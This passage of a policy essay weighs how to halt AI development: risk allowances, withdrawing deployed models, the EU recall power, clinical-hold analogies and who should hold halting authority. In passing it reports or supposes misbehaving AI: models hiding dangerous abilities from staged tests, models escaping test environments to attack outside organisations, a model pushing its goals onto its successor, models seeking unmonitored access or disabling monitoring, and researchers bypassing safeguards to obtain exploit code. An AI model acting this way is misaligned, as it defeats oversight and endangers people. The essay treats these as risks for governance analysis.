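A regulator could also approve a run in stages. The developer would train the model partway and let assessors test it, then continue only if the updated risk estimate still fitted within the allowance. Assessors could then stop the run before the developer had taken the whole risk, but only if their tests found the danger. A model that concealed a dangerous ability could pass every stage, and much of the 0.0060 risk would then come when people first used it.

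## Whether models already in use must be withdrawn

A halt on training alone leaves existing models in use, and in the example ledger they keep adding 0.0003 of hazard a month. Once the allowance reaches zero, a full stop requires withdrawing them, while a capability freeze lets them stay in use and accepts that the total will exceed the allowance. A net-risk rule would keep a model only for work that passes the rule's test, and opponents of an automatic halt would decide separately for each model whether to withdraw it.

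One argument for not withdrawing existing models is that a year of use has exposed many of their faults, while a new model's faults are unknown. That may justify assigning an old model a lower monthly hazard, but not a hazard of zero.

### How to withdraw a model

The method depends on who holds the model's weights.

| Where the model runs | Who has to act | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers, for customers | The developer and any cloud companies that resell access | Stored weights; other products that use the same model |
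| Inside the developer | The developer | Stored weights; use that outsiders can't see |
| On a government's or client's own computers | The client | Any copy the client keeps |
| On anyone's computer, from openly released weights | Everyone who has a copy | Nearly all copies |

Hosted models are the easiest to withdraw, but a developer can remove a model from one product and still offer it elsewhere. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and four other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, they remained available to other companies' software through the API. A halting rule should therefore cover every use of the same weights.

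Withdrawing a model inside a company means cutting off access for staff and automated agents. OpenAI paused some work on its top model in August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The AI Futures Project suggests giving a named person the power to withdraw internal models that seem too risky. Few companies have published detailed plans. ZURB, a design company, reports that Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their plans for containing a model that turns against its maker, and that the best score was 3 out of 5.

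A developer can cut off a client that rents access to a model, but not one that runs the weights on its own computers. A contract could require the client to delete the weights on request, but if the client is a military agency with a classified network, the developer may be unable to verify the deletion.

Nobody can recall openly released weights. Regulators could remove the official download and press cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which would make it less convenient to use but leave private copies intact. Releasing weights by mistake is therefore permanent, unlike mistakenly withdrawing a hosted model, which the company can restore a week later.

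In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposes drills in which regulators measure how long it takes to withdraw a deployed system. These drills would be most useful for models on clients' computers, where delays are most likely.

### Ordinary retirements

AI companies regularly retire models to free computing power for newer ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the drawbacks: users have to switch, researchers can no longer use the old model for comparison, and retirement may carry risks for safety and for the model's welfare. Users usually get weeks or months of warning.

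Users may object strongly to losing a model. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days, after many complained. Some had grown attached to its personality. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. A regulator that withdrew a popular model on safety grounds should expect similar pressure.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases or puts to significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* also commits the company to interviewing models before retiring them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

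Keeping a withdrawn model's weights makes it easy to reverse a mistaken withdrawal. But someone could steal them, and a company short of money might put the model back into use. After a safety withdrawal, the weights should probably go into storage that neither the company nor the regulator can open alone.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of a government forcing a frontier model out of use began on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted cybersecurity partners.

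In 2026, Anthropic received an American export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable both for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models kept running, and the directive did not bar American employees from using the withdrawn ones internally. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

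The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the withdrawal removed almost none of the hazard that had prompted it.

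Access returned in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. According to GovConWire, these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, with a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the requests it blocks.

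A developer can support a recall power in principle and still contest its use against its own model. Anthropic objected to recalling a widely used model over one narrow flaw, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. According to Bove, Amodei had resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Yet Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that releases be "blocked or reversed" if models fail high safety standards. It would limit the government's power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

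Other safety restrictions have been easier to carry out. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and restored the previous version within days. Withholding a model before release avoids suddenly taking it away from customers. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group that month, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

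### The EU's recall power

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes back or disables what customers already have. The Commission can discuss the risk with the provider before making a request. If the provider offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

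These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, which *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes as less simple than their title suggests. On 11 September, a spokesman warned that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen, 2026).

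The Commission is not known to have used the recall power. Its most prominent cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke out of test environments and attacked outside organisations. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or January.

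The recall power may not apply to every dangerous model. The AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during internal testing. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

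An EU recall also covers only the European market. If Europeans accounted for a fifth of the use recorded in the ledger, and hazard were proportional to use, a recall would cut the monthly hazard from 0.0003 to 0.00024. The remaining allowance would last 14 months instead of 11, but a catastrophe that began elsewhere could still reach Europe.

In June, American officials used export controls, which let them act within hours but did not require them to give reasons. By August, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

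### Who depends on a withdrawn model

Two days after the June directive, more than 100 technology and cybersecurity executives asked the government to lift it. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they argued that the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that a blunt restriction could slow the repair of software flaws and push people towards "less transparent channels". Companies that sell or use AI have an interest in keeping access, but delayed repairs still do harm.

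A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records would also need time to replace it. Staff could go back to writing the summaries by hand or switch to another model, but either change could cause mistakes if they had only one evening to make it.

A grace period for essential users need not add much risk. If these users account for a tenth of use, and hazard is proportional to use, three extra months would add 0.00009, or less than 3 percent of the ledger's remaining allowance. The regulator would have to reserve this amount and approve the list of essential users in advance, because otherwise many companies would claim to be essential when the deadline arrived.

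Withdrawals may also affect which models people choose later. Fortune reported that the June directive intensified calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and infrastructure that a foreign government can't cut off. Some customers may therefore prefer open-weight models, which no regulator can recall. An arbitrary withdrawal could make later withdrawals less effective, even if they were better justified.

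### Lighter measures on the example ledger

A regulator could remove a model's risky functions, restrict who may use it, or make customers return to an older version. Suppose two-thirds of the ledger's monthly hazard comes from people misusing models, and one-third from models acting against their developers' intentions.

Filters that stop 90 percent of misuse would lower the monthly total from 0.0003 to 0.00012. Restricting access to vetted organisations might stop the same share of misuse and, by halving use, also halve the risk that doesn't come from misuse, for a total of 0.00007. Older models are less capable but may have weaker safeguards. ZURB reports that Anthropic left one in service after it produced prohibited content in ten out of ten attempts. If the older models are one-third less hazardous, their total is 0.0002 a month.

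Some users will switch to other companies' models. The table uses invented figures for the share of use that moves: 10 percent after filtering, 50 percent after access limits, 20 percent after a return to older models and 80 percent after full withdrawal. It also rests on the assumption that the other models are as hazardous as the originals for the same amount of use.

| Measure | Developer's monthly hazard | Added at other companies | Remaining 0.0033 lasts, developer only | Remaining 0.0033 lasts, all companies |
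|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.00030 | 0 | 11 months | 11 months |
| Filters on risky functions | 0.00012 | 0.00003 | 27 months | 22 months |
| Vetted users only | 0.00007 | 0.00015 | 47 months | 15 months |
| Older models | 0.00020 | 0.00006 | 16 months | 13 months |
| Full withdrawal | 0 | 0.00024 | Indefinitely | 14 months |

The best measure depends on whose risk the allowance covers. If it covers only the developer's, full withdrawal appears to eliminate the risk, because the risk that former users create with other companies' models isn't counted. If it covers the whole industry's, filters do best on these assumptions. Full withdrawal would do better only if less than half of the use moved to other companies. That is more likely if the regulator withdraws all comparable models at once, because users would have fewer alternatives.

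Models left in use under any of the lighter measures would still add hazard, so these measures are better suited to the warning bands than to the period after the allowance runs out. Filters would meet the second band's limit of 0.0002 a month but not the third band's limit of 0.0001, while vetted access would meet both.

### When withdrawal raises total risk

Let h be the monthly hazard from the withdrawn model, s the share of its use that moves to substitutes, and k the hazard of those substitutes relative to the original for the same use. Let D be the monthly hazard from other sources that the model had been helping to prevent, for example by finding software flaws. Withdrawal raises total risk if

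s × k × h + D > h

If the ledger's models prevented no hazard from other sources (D = 0) and 80 percent of their use moved to substitutes, withdrawing them would raise total risk only if the substitutes were more than 25 percent riskier. If the models had been preventing 0.0001 a month of that hazard, withdrawal with the same 80 percent switching would raise total risk even if the substitutes were up to 17 percent safer.

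Withdrawal is most useful against a fault that other models don't share. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a model caught trying to make its successor adopt its goals instead of its developer's. Users who switched to another model would probably avoid that fault. Withdrawing one company's model achieves much less if the danger is an ability that competitors' models also have, as Anthropic's tests suggested in June.

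An assessor would need evidence of how many users switch and what they switch to. Usage records from other AI companies for the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable could provide some. Regulators could ask for these records now, before they have to decide on another withdrawal.

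## Who should have the power to order a halt

A halting rule needs a halt authority, a person or body with the power to order a halt and to lift it. Medicine has decades of experience with stopping dangerous experiments. During a drug trial, an independent committee monitors the results and advises the company, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order the company to stop.

### Data monitoring committees

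The company behind a drug trial, known as the sponsor, usually doesn't see how patients on the drug compare with those in the control group, because that knowledge might change how it runs the trial. But someone has to check the results during the trial, in case the drug is killing people. A data monitoring committee of outside experts therefore sees separate results for each group and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed formal committees of this kind in 1967, because they thought people who had designed a trial could not judge its early results objectively.

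Under the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the sponsor normally helps choose the committee's members, who include doctors from the relevant specialties and a biostatistician. An ethicist may join if the trial is unusually risky. Members can be paid for committee work but should have no other ongoing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. The FDA also advises against choosing people with strong known views about the treatment, which it calls an intellectual conflict of interest. It warns that too strict a definition of independence would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, since most of them have worked with others in their field.

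Members of a clinical trial's data monitoring committee (DMC) agree to a written charter before they see any results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets when they meet, which data they see, who may attend, what they may recommend and what evidence would justify stopping early. It should also bar them from redesigning the trial once they have seen unblinded results. The sponsor can attend the open part of a meeting, but the closed part is limited to the members and the statistician who prepared the figures. The committee then tells the sponsor as little as it can. If all is well, its report may be a single sentence: "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed."

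The committee can only advise, and the sponsor makes the final decision. American regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious harm.

### Alpha spending

A committee that keeps checking a clinical trial for a difference between two groups will eventually find one by chance, even if the treatment does nothing. Most trials accept a 5 percent chance, called alpha, of such a false finding. If a committee applied that standard at each of five evenly spaced checks, its overall chance of a false finding would be about 14 percent.

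Stopping boundaries correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. The usual measure is the p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares three common boundaries for a trial with five checks. Pocock's requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every check. Peto's requires one below 0.001 at the first four checks and below 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is extremely strict at first and relaxes to about 0.04 by the last check.

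Alpha spending treats the 5 percent as a fixed allowance and sets in advance how much of it the committee may use by each stage. Let t be the share of the planned data that the trial has collected so far. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives two standard formulas, which the statisticians Lan and DeMets devised to imitate the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries:

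Pocock type: α × ln(1 + (e − 1) × t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 × (1 − Φ(z ÷ √t))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is 1.96 when α is 0.05.

| Share of data collected | Alpha used, Pocock type | Alpha used, O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.0179 | 0.0001 |
| 50 percent | 0.0310 | 0.0056 |
| 75 percent | 0.0414 | 0.0236 |
| 100 percent | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

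A committee that uses some alpha on an early check doesn't get it back when the trial continues, and a risk allowance works the same way. O'Brien–Fleming alpha spending saves most of the alpha for late in the trial, when there is more data. A Brazilian trial of surgical clot removal for stroke used alpha spending and stopped early because the treatment worked. After 174 of the 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, the p-value was 0.004, below the threshold of 0.0125 for that check.

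Alpha measures the chance of a wrong conclusion, whereas a risk allowance measures the chance of the harm itself. The formulas also require knowing how large the trial will be. Nobody knows how many generations of AI models are to come, so a regulator couldn't say that development was 50 percent complete and release half of the allowance.

The method is more useful for rationing false alarms. Suppose an outside body tests a developer every month, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly indicating danger. If the errors are independent, the developer has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. To keep the yearly chance to 5 percent, each test would need a false alarm rate of 0.43 percent, but tests that strict would miss more real dangers. The FDA notes that committees usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. An AI regulator might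 likewise accept a 20 percent chance of a false alarm each year, or 1.8 percent per test.

Ciolino and colleagues advise committees that monitor clinical trials to treat stopping boundaries as guidelines and to consider the rest of the evidence too. Medicine therefore combines a limit set in advance with judgment at the time, although the stakes in a single trial are low enough that an occasional error is tolerable.

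### The torcetrapib trial

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol, would prevent heart attacks. According to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, the main trial enrolled 15,067 patients. About half took torcetrapib with a statin, a standard cholesterol drug, and the rest took only the statin.

On 1 December 2006, the committee called Pfizer to recommend stopping the trial. Eighty-two patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and heart failure showed a similar gap. If the drug had made no difference, a split that uneven would have occurred in about one in 100 trials.

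Pfizer stopped the trial the next day. According to Berenson (2006), in *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer*, the chief scientist heard the news at seven in the morning, senior executives were discussing it by eight, and they made their decision less than three hours later. That night, Pfizer abandoned the drug, torcetrapib, and lost an investment of nearly $1 billion. Two days earlier, its chief executive had told the public that torcetrapib might prove to be one of the biggest advances against heart disease in a generation.

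Pfizer had hired the monitors who told it to stop the trial, so monitors paid by a company can still deliver very bad news. But Pfizer would have found it hard to ignore them, because the evidence was clear, the FDA could have halted the trial itself, and no regulator was likely to approve the drug afterwards.

Comparison with the control group revealed the danger. The patients had heart disease or diabetes, and about 0.7 percent of those on the statin alone had died, compared with 1.1 percent of those who also took torcetrapib. Doctors who saw only the 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group, spread over more than two years and about 100 hospitals and clinics, could easily have attributed them to the patients' existing illnesses.

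### Clinical holds

A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one that is under way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the FDA's comments on a planned trial are only advice, and the sponsor doesn't have to change anything unless a hold order accompanies them.

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for halting a trial. For an early trial, the main ones are that patients face an unreasonable and significant risk, the researchers are unqualified, the information given to them is misleading or incomplete, and the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks. The FDA can also halt a later trial if its design clearly can't answer the trial's question.

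The head of the responsible FDA division usually issues the order to halt a trial, and can do so by telephone. The FDA tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor first unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. After ordering a hold, the FDA has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. Once the sponsor has responded to every problem, the FDA has another 30 days to accept or reject the response. The trial stays on hold until the FDA allows it to resume, even if the agency misses its deadline. A sponsor that disagrees can ask for reconsideration.

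A complete hold stops new patients from joining, and patients already in the trial normally come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A partial hold stops only some of the work. For example, CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* describes a trial that stopped enrolling after serious safety events in four patients, including one death linked to treatment. Patients already in the trial could keep taking the drug.

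The FDA can also loosen a hold when circumstances change. In July 2014 it halted a trial of an Ebola drug, TKM-Ebola, after healthy volunteers showed signs of an immune reaction. In August, as the Ebola epidemic in West Africa worsened, the FDA changed this to a partial hold, which opened the way for treating infected patients (described in *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*). The drug was no safer, but infected patients had far more to gain from it than healthy volunteers did.

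### How often holds occur and how long they last

In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first applications to test a drug in people. It put 125 of them, about 9 percent, on hold within 30 days. The most common reason for a hold was problems with manufacturing and product quality. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

The drug centre's holds have become more frequent since then, reaching 380 in the 2022 fiscal year, the most in 12 years, according to *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. This figure covers all holds, so it isn't directly comparable with the 125. Holds on gene and cell therapies, which a different FDA centre handles, fell by 52 percent between 2018 and 2022, to 70.

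Clinical holds vary widely in length. Among 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021, those imposed because of toxicity took a median of 74 days to resolve. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* mentions a hold on a Bluebird Bio gene therapy that lasted a year. Outsiders mostly learn about individual holds from the companies, so published lists probably leave out many.

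These figures suggest that an industry can tolerate frequent compulsory halts if most of them are temporary and there is a known way to end them. They don't show how an industry would cope with a full stop once the risk allowance runs out, because no improvement could end that halt.

### What carries over to AI

A data monitoring committee in a clinical trial depends on a control group and on harms it can count. A committee monitoring for AI catastrophe would have neither, because there is no identical world in which the developer never released its model, and the number of catastrophes would stay at zero until it was too late to stop. The committee could count only lesser failures, such as a model's attempts to disable its monitoring.

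AI companies also know more than their monitors. In a drug trial, the monitoring committee sees results that the sponsor can't, but an AI company sees everything first and decides what its evaluators may look at. Sending raw safety logs to the evaluators automatically, before the company's staff can select or edit them, would partly fix this.

The clinical hold applies better to AI, because the FDA can act without a control group or a count of deaths. In February 2025, it put a late-stage trial of Moderna's norovirus vaccine on hold over a single case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, as BioWorld reported. An AI regulator could stop a training run after one serious incident. It would also be useful if the regulator could order a hold for lack of information about risk, because it would not have to prove that a model was dangerous. It would have to use this power carefully,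 since no developer can yet provide enough information to rule out catastrophe.

Among the competing halting rules, a capability freeze resembles a partial hold that keeps current patients on a drug, and a full stop resembles a complete hold.

### Company boards and safety officers

A company's own leaders have the best access and can act fastest. A safety officer with the authority to shut down a model could do so within minutes, while an outside body was still asking what had happened. The AI Futures Project also wants companies to plan for events such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or a model caught seeking unmonitored access to the company's datacentre.

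A company's board answers for its finances, and its safety officer usually reports to people whose wealth depends on the company's growth, so either may hesitate to order a halt. Even clear legal authority may not be enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its undisputed power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Although that dispute did not concern a halt, a board that ordered an expensive one could face the same threat.

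Company officers are therefore in a good position to start a halt in an emergency, but others should also have that power. Officers are poorly placed to decide when to lift a halt.

### Embedded evaluators and the dispute over self-regulation

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of embedded evaluators, and named METR as an example of a suitable organisation. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called on governments to require other frontier companies to host evaluators too.

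Karpf objects that bank supervisors have influence because the law puts them there and backs them with large fines. He thinks evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that the money to pay them equally would come from funders who are deeply invested in the company.

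Karpf is right that embedded evaluators have no power to halt anything. METR can examine Anthropic's evidence and publish its disagreement, as it did over the company's risk reports, but Anthropic decides what happens next and could end the arrangement. But the torcetrapib committee shows that he is too pessimistic about company-funded monitoring. Members of such committees usually have careers elsewhere and don't spend every day among the sponsor's staff. Embedded evaluators learn more, but they also form closer ties with the staff.

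Much of the dispute is about who enforces the arrangement. Amodei also wants a legal requirement, so he and Karpf disagree less about embedded evaluators than about how much to trust a system that AI companies helped design. Karpf cites Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

A regulator could address some of Karpf's concerns by charging developers a fee, then hiring and assigning the evaluators itself. It could also bar evaluators from working for a company for, say, two years after evaluating its systems. Evaluators should send any recommendation to halt to the regulator and the company at the same time. The FDA already asks sponsors to report all safety recommendations from their monitoring committees, so the agency would know if a sponsor ignored one.

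### Pooled assessors and state auditors

Under the AI Futures Project's proposed risk cap, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, but the government would enforce the limit. The assessors would have considerable power without having to take responsibility for a halt, which may make them more candid. However, a company trying to avoid a halt would only need to influence their estimate.

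The group suggests that governments could certify independent auditors, as they approve the bodies that accredit colleges or inspect ships. Other possible auditors include a government agency, staff from rival companies and AI systems. Rivals would understand the technology well, but they would gain from a competitor's halt. The group recommends vetting individual auditors and settling their access in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate this during an emergency.

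Illinois has the first state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An audit can reveal that a company has broken its own safety rules, but someone other than the auditor has to act on the findings to stop a training run.

Annual audits are also too infrequent for a developer close to its limit. The developer in the example ledger has 11 months of allowance left, so it could pass one audit and run out before the next, even without training anything new. The comparison with Enron also applies if developers choose and pay their auditors.

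### The EU AI Office and an American agency

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to having the FDA's powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to source code. A scientific panel can alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. This resembles the arrangement in medicine, where advisers examine the evidence and an authority can act on it.

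As an authority over training, the AI Office is much weaker than the FDA. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep training its successor in the United States. The office's small evaluation unit would also struggle to judge the evidence from every major developer.

An American agency could have authority over training as well as release, since many of the leading developers are American. No American agency is known to have a standing power over AI comparable to a clinical hold. The AI Futures Project believes the government could already require companies to slow down, but that an agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress. Amodei's legislative principles would give an agency the power to block individual models, but not to halt development in general.

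| Candidate | Access | Independence from developers | Power to bind | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board or safety officer | Complete | Low | Complete, within the company | Investors, staff and lost revenue |
| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's, while the company allows it | Moderate | None | Loss of access; job offers |
| Pooled assessors (proposed) | An employee's, required by law | Moderate to high | Indirect, through a government limit | Lobbying over each estimate |
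| Auditors under the Illinois law | Whatever the yearly audit covers | Depends on who hires them | None on their own | Fees and repeat business |
| EU AI Office | Documents, models and source code on request | High | Fines and withdrawal within the EU | Few staff; foreign governments |
| American agency (proposed) | Whatever Congress grants | High, unless the industry captures it | Complete, within the United States | Lobbying and political interference |

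None of the six combines full access, independence and binding authority. The most promising arrangement is the medical one, in which evaluators inside the company find problems and an outside agency orders the halt.

### Misuse against a disfavoured company

An official with the power to halt a developer could use it to ruin the company. The AI Futures Project considers risk assessments more open to political abuse than rules about computing power. If every company may use at most 5 percent of its chips to improve capabilities, a hostile official can't easily apply a stricter standard to one of them. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a violation, but that would be easier for investigators to prove than a biased judgment about risk.

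The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows why companies might worry. It singled out Anthropic, although the company's tests indicated that competitors' models had the same abilities. Officials may simply have acted quickly on the one report they had, but they did not have to give reasons, so outsiders had little basis for telling caution from favouritism.

The rules for clinical holds protect companies by listing the permitted grounds in law, making a named official responsible, requiring written reasons within 30 days, and allowing an appeal. An AI law could add a duty to treat like cases alike. If an agency halted one model because of a particular ability, it would have to test comparable models within a few weeks and halt those that had the same ability and equally weak safeguards.

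These protections work only if courts and officials respect them, and they can slow an urgent decision. Letting the agency act first and explain later, as the FDA can, removes most of the delay. The agency could also show favouritism by failing to halt a company it liked. Publishing every recommendation from the evaluators would make favouritism harder to hide, even if each recommendation were a single sentence like a monitoring committee's.

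### Starting and lifting a halt

Several bodies could share the power to halt. Suppose a company's safety officer, its embedded evaluators and an agency each have a 70 percent chance of recognising a real danger and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a year. If their errors are independent, the chances of halting for a real danger and of halting on a false alarm depend heavily on how many of them must agree.

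| Who must agree | Chance of halting for a real danger | Chance of a false halt in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 97 percent | 14 percent |
| Any two | 78 percent | 0.7 percent |
| All three | 34 percent | 0.01 percent |

The best arrangement may be to let any one of them start a 30-day halt and require two to extend it. Most dangers would then lead to at least a short halt, and few halts caused by false alarms would last beyond 30 days. But the three would rely on much of the same company data, so they would miss some of the same dangers, which makes the first row too optimistic.

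Lifting a halt should be harder than starting one. Under the FDA's rules, a halted trial doesn't resume just because the agency is slow to answer. The same rule would suit AI, but it would let a hostile agency prolong a halt by doing nothing. If the agency missed its deadline, the decision could pass to an appeals panel while the halt stayed in force.

The halt authority should also not be able to enlarge the risk allowance. It could approve a training run that fit within the remaining allowance, but once that ran out, only the body that set the original total, such as a legislature, could grant more. Otherwise every developer that ran out would ask the halt authority for a larger allowance, and its officials would face far more pressure than if they had no power to grant one.

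## Whether a company would keep its promise when halting is costly

A halt authority can order a company to stop, but the order works only if the company obeys. A company may sincerely promise to obey, but when its risk allowance runs out years later, obeying could cost it billions of dollars.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives a well-known example of time inconsistency. A government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them, and builders expect this, so they build there anyway.

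Suppose a company's promise to halt is worth $3 billion to it, because it attracts staff and reassures regulators. The company sees a 10 percent chance that the promise will fall due, in which case halting would cost it $20 billion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so the promise is worth making. If it does fall due, however, the company has already had most of the benefit and now faces the full $20 billion. On purely financial grounds, it will halt only if

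q × F + R > G

where G is what it would gain by carrying on, F is the penalty for doing so, q is the chance that it gets caught and has to pay, and R is the value of the trust it would lose.

Data centres, loans and software that hospitals use every day all depend on AI development continuing. The more people count on it continuing, the more harm a halt would do and the less likely a halt becomes, which gives the next investor a reason to count on it too.

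### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training or delay the release of new models whenever it could build models that it could not yet manage under the matching safety procedures. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. A model that could help someone make biological weapons, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic described the early levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined.

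Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the unilateral pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained in the accompanying post that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.

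Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to build the later safeguards. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company could have defined the later levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, on which the company grades its own progress. The company's remaining commitment to delay development depends partly on its competitors.

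Some people had probably joined or supported Anthropic because of the pledge. Amodei writes that many of its thousands of recruits came because they knew the company for some responsible practice. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), an article in The Next Web, reports that the organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge.

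Anthropic learned some things after 2023, such as how ambiguous its tests would be, but it had foreseen the hardest problem. By its own account, it recognised from the start that it might be unable to build some later safeguards alone, and hoped governments would help by the time it needed them. A promise to pause until safeguards are ready matters most when they turn out to be very hard to build. Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation came closer, before reaching the levels it covered, so it never had to break it. A company with a risk allowance could do the same by raising the total after using 80 percent of it.

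### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their work twice in 2026. Three of the four pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and the fourth delayed pretraining.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
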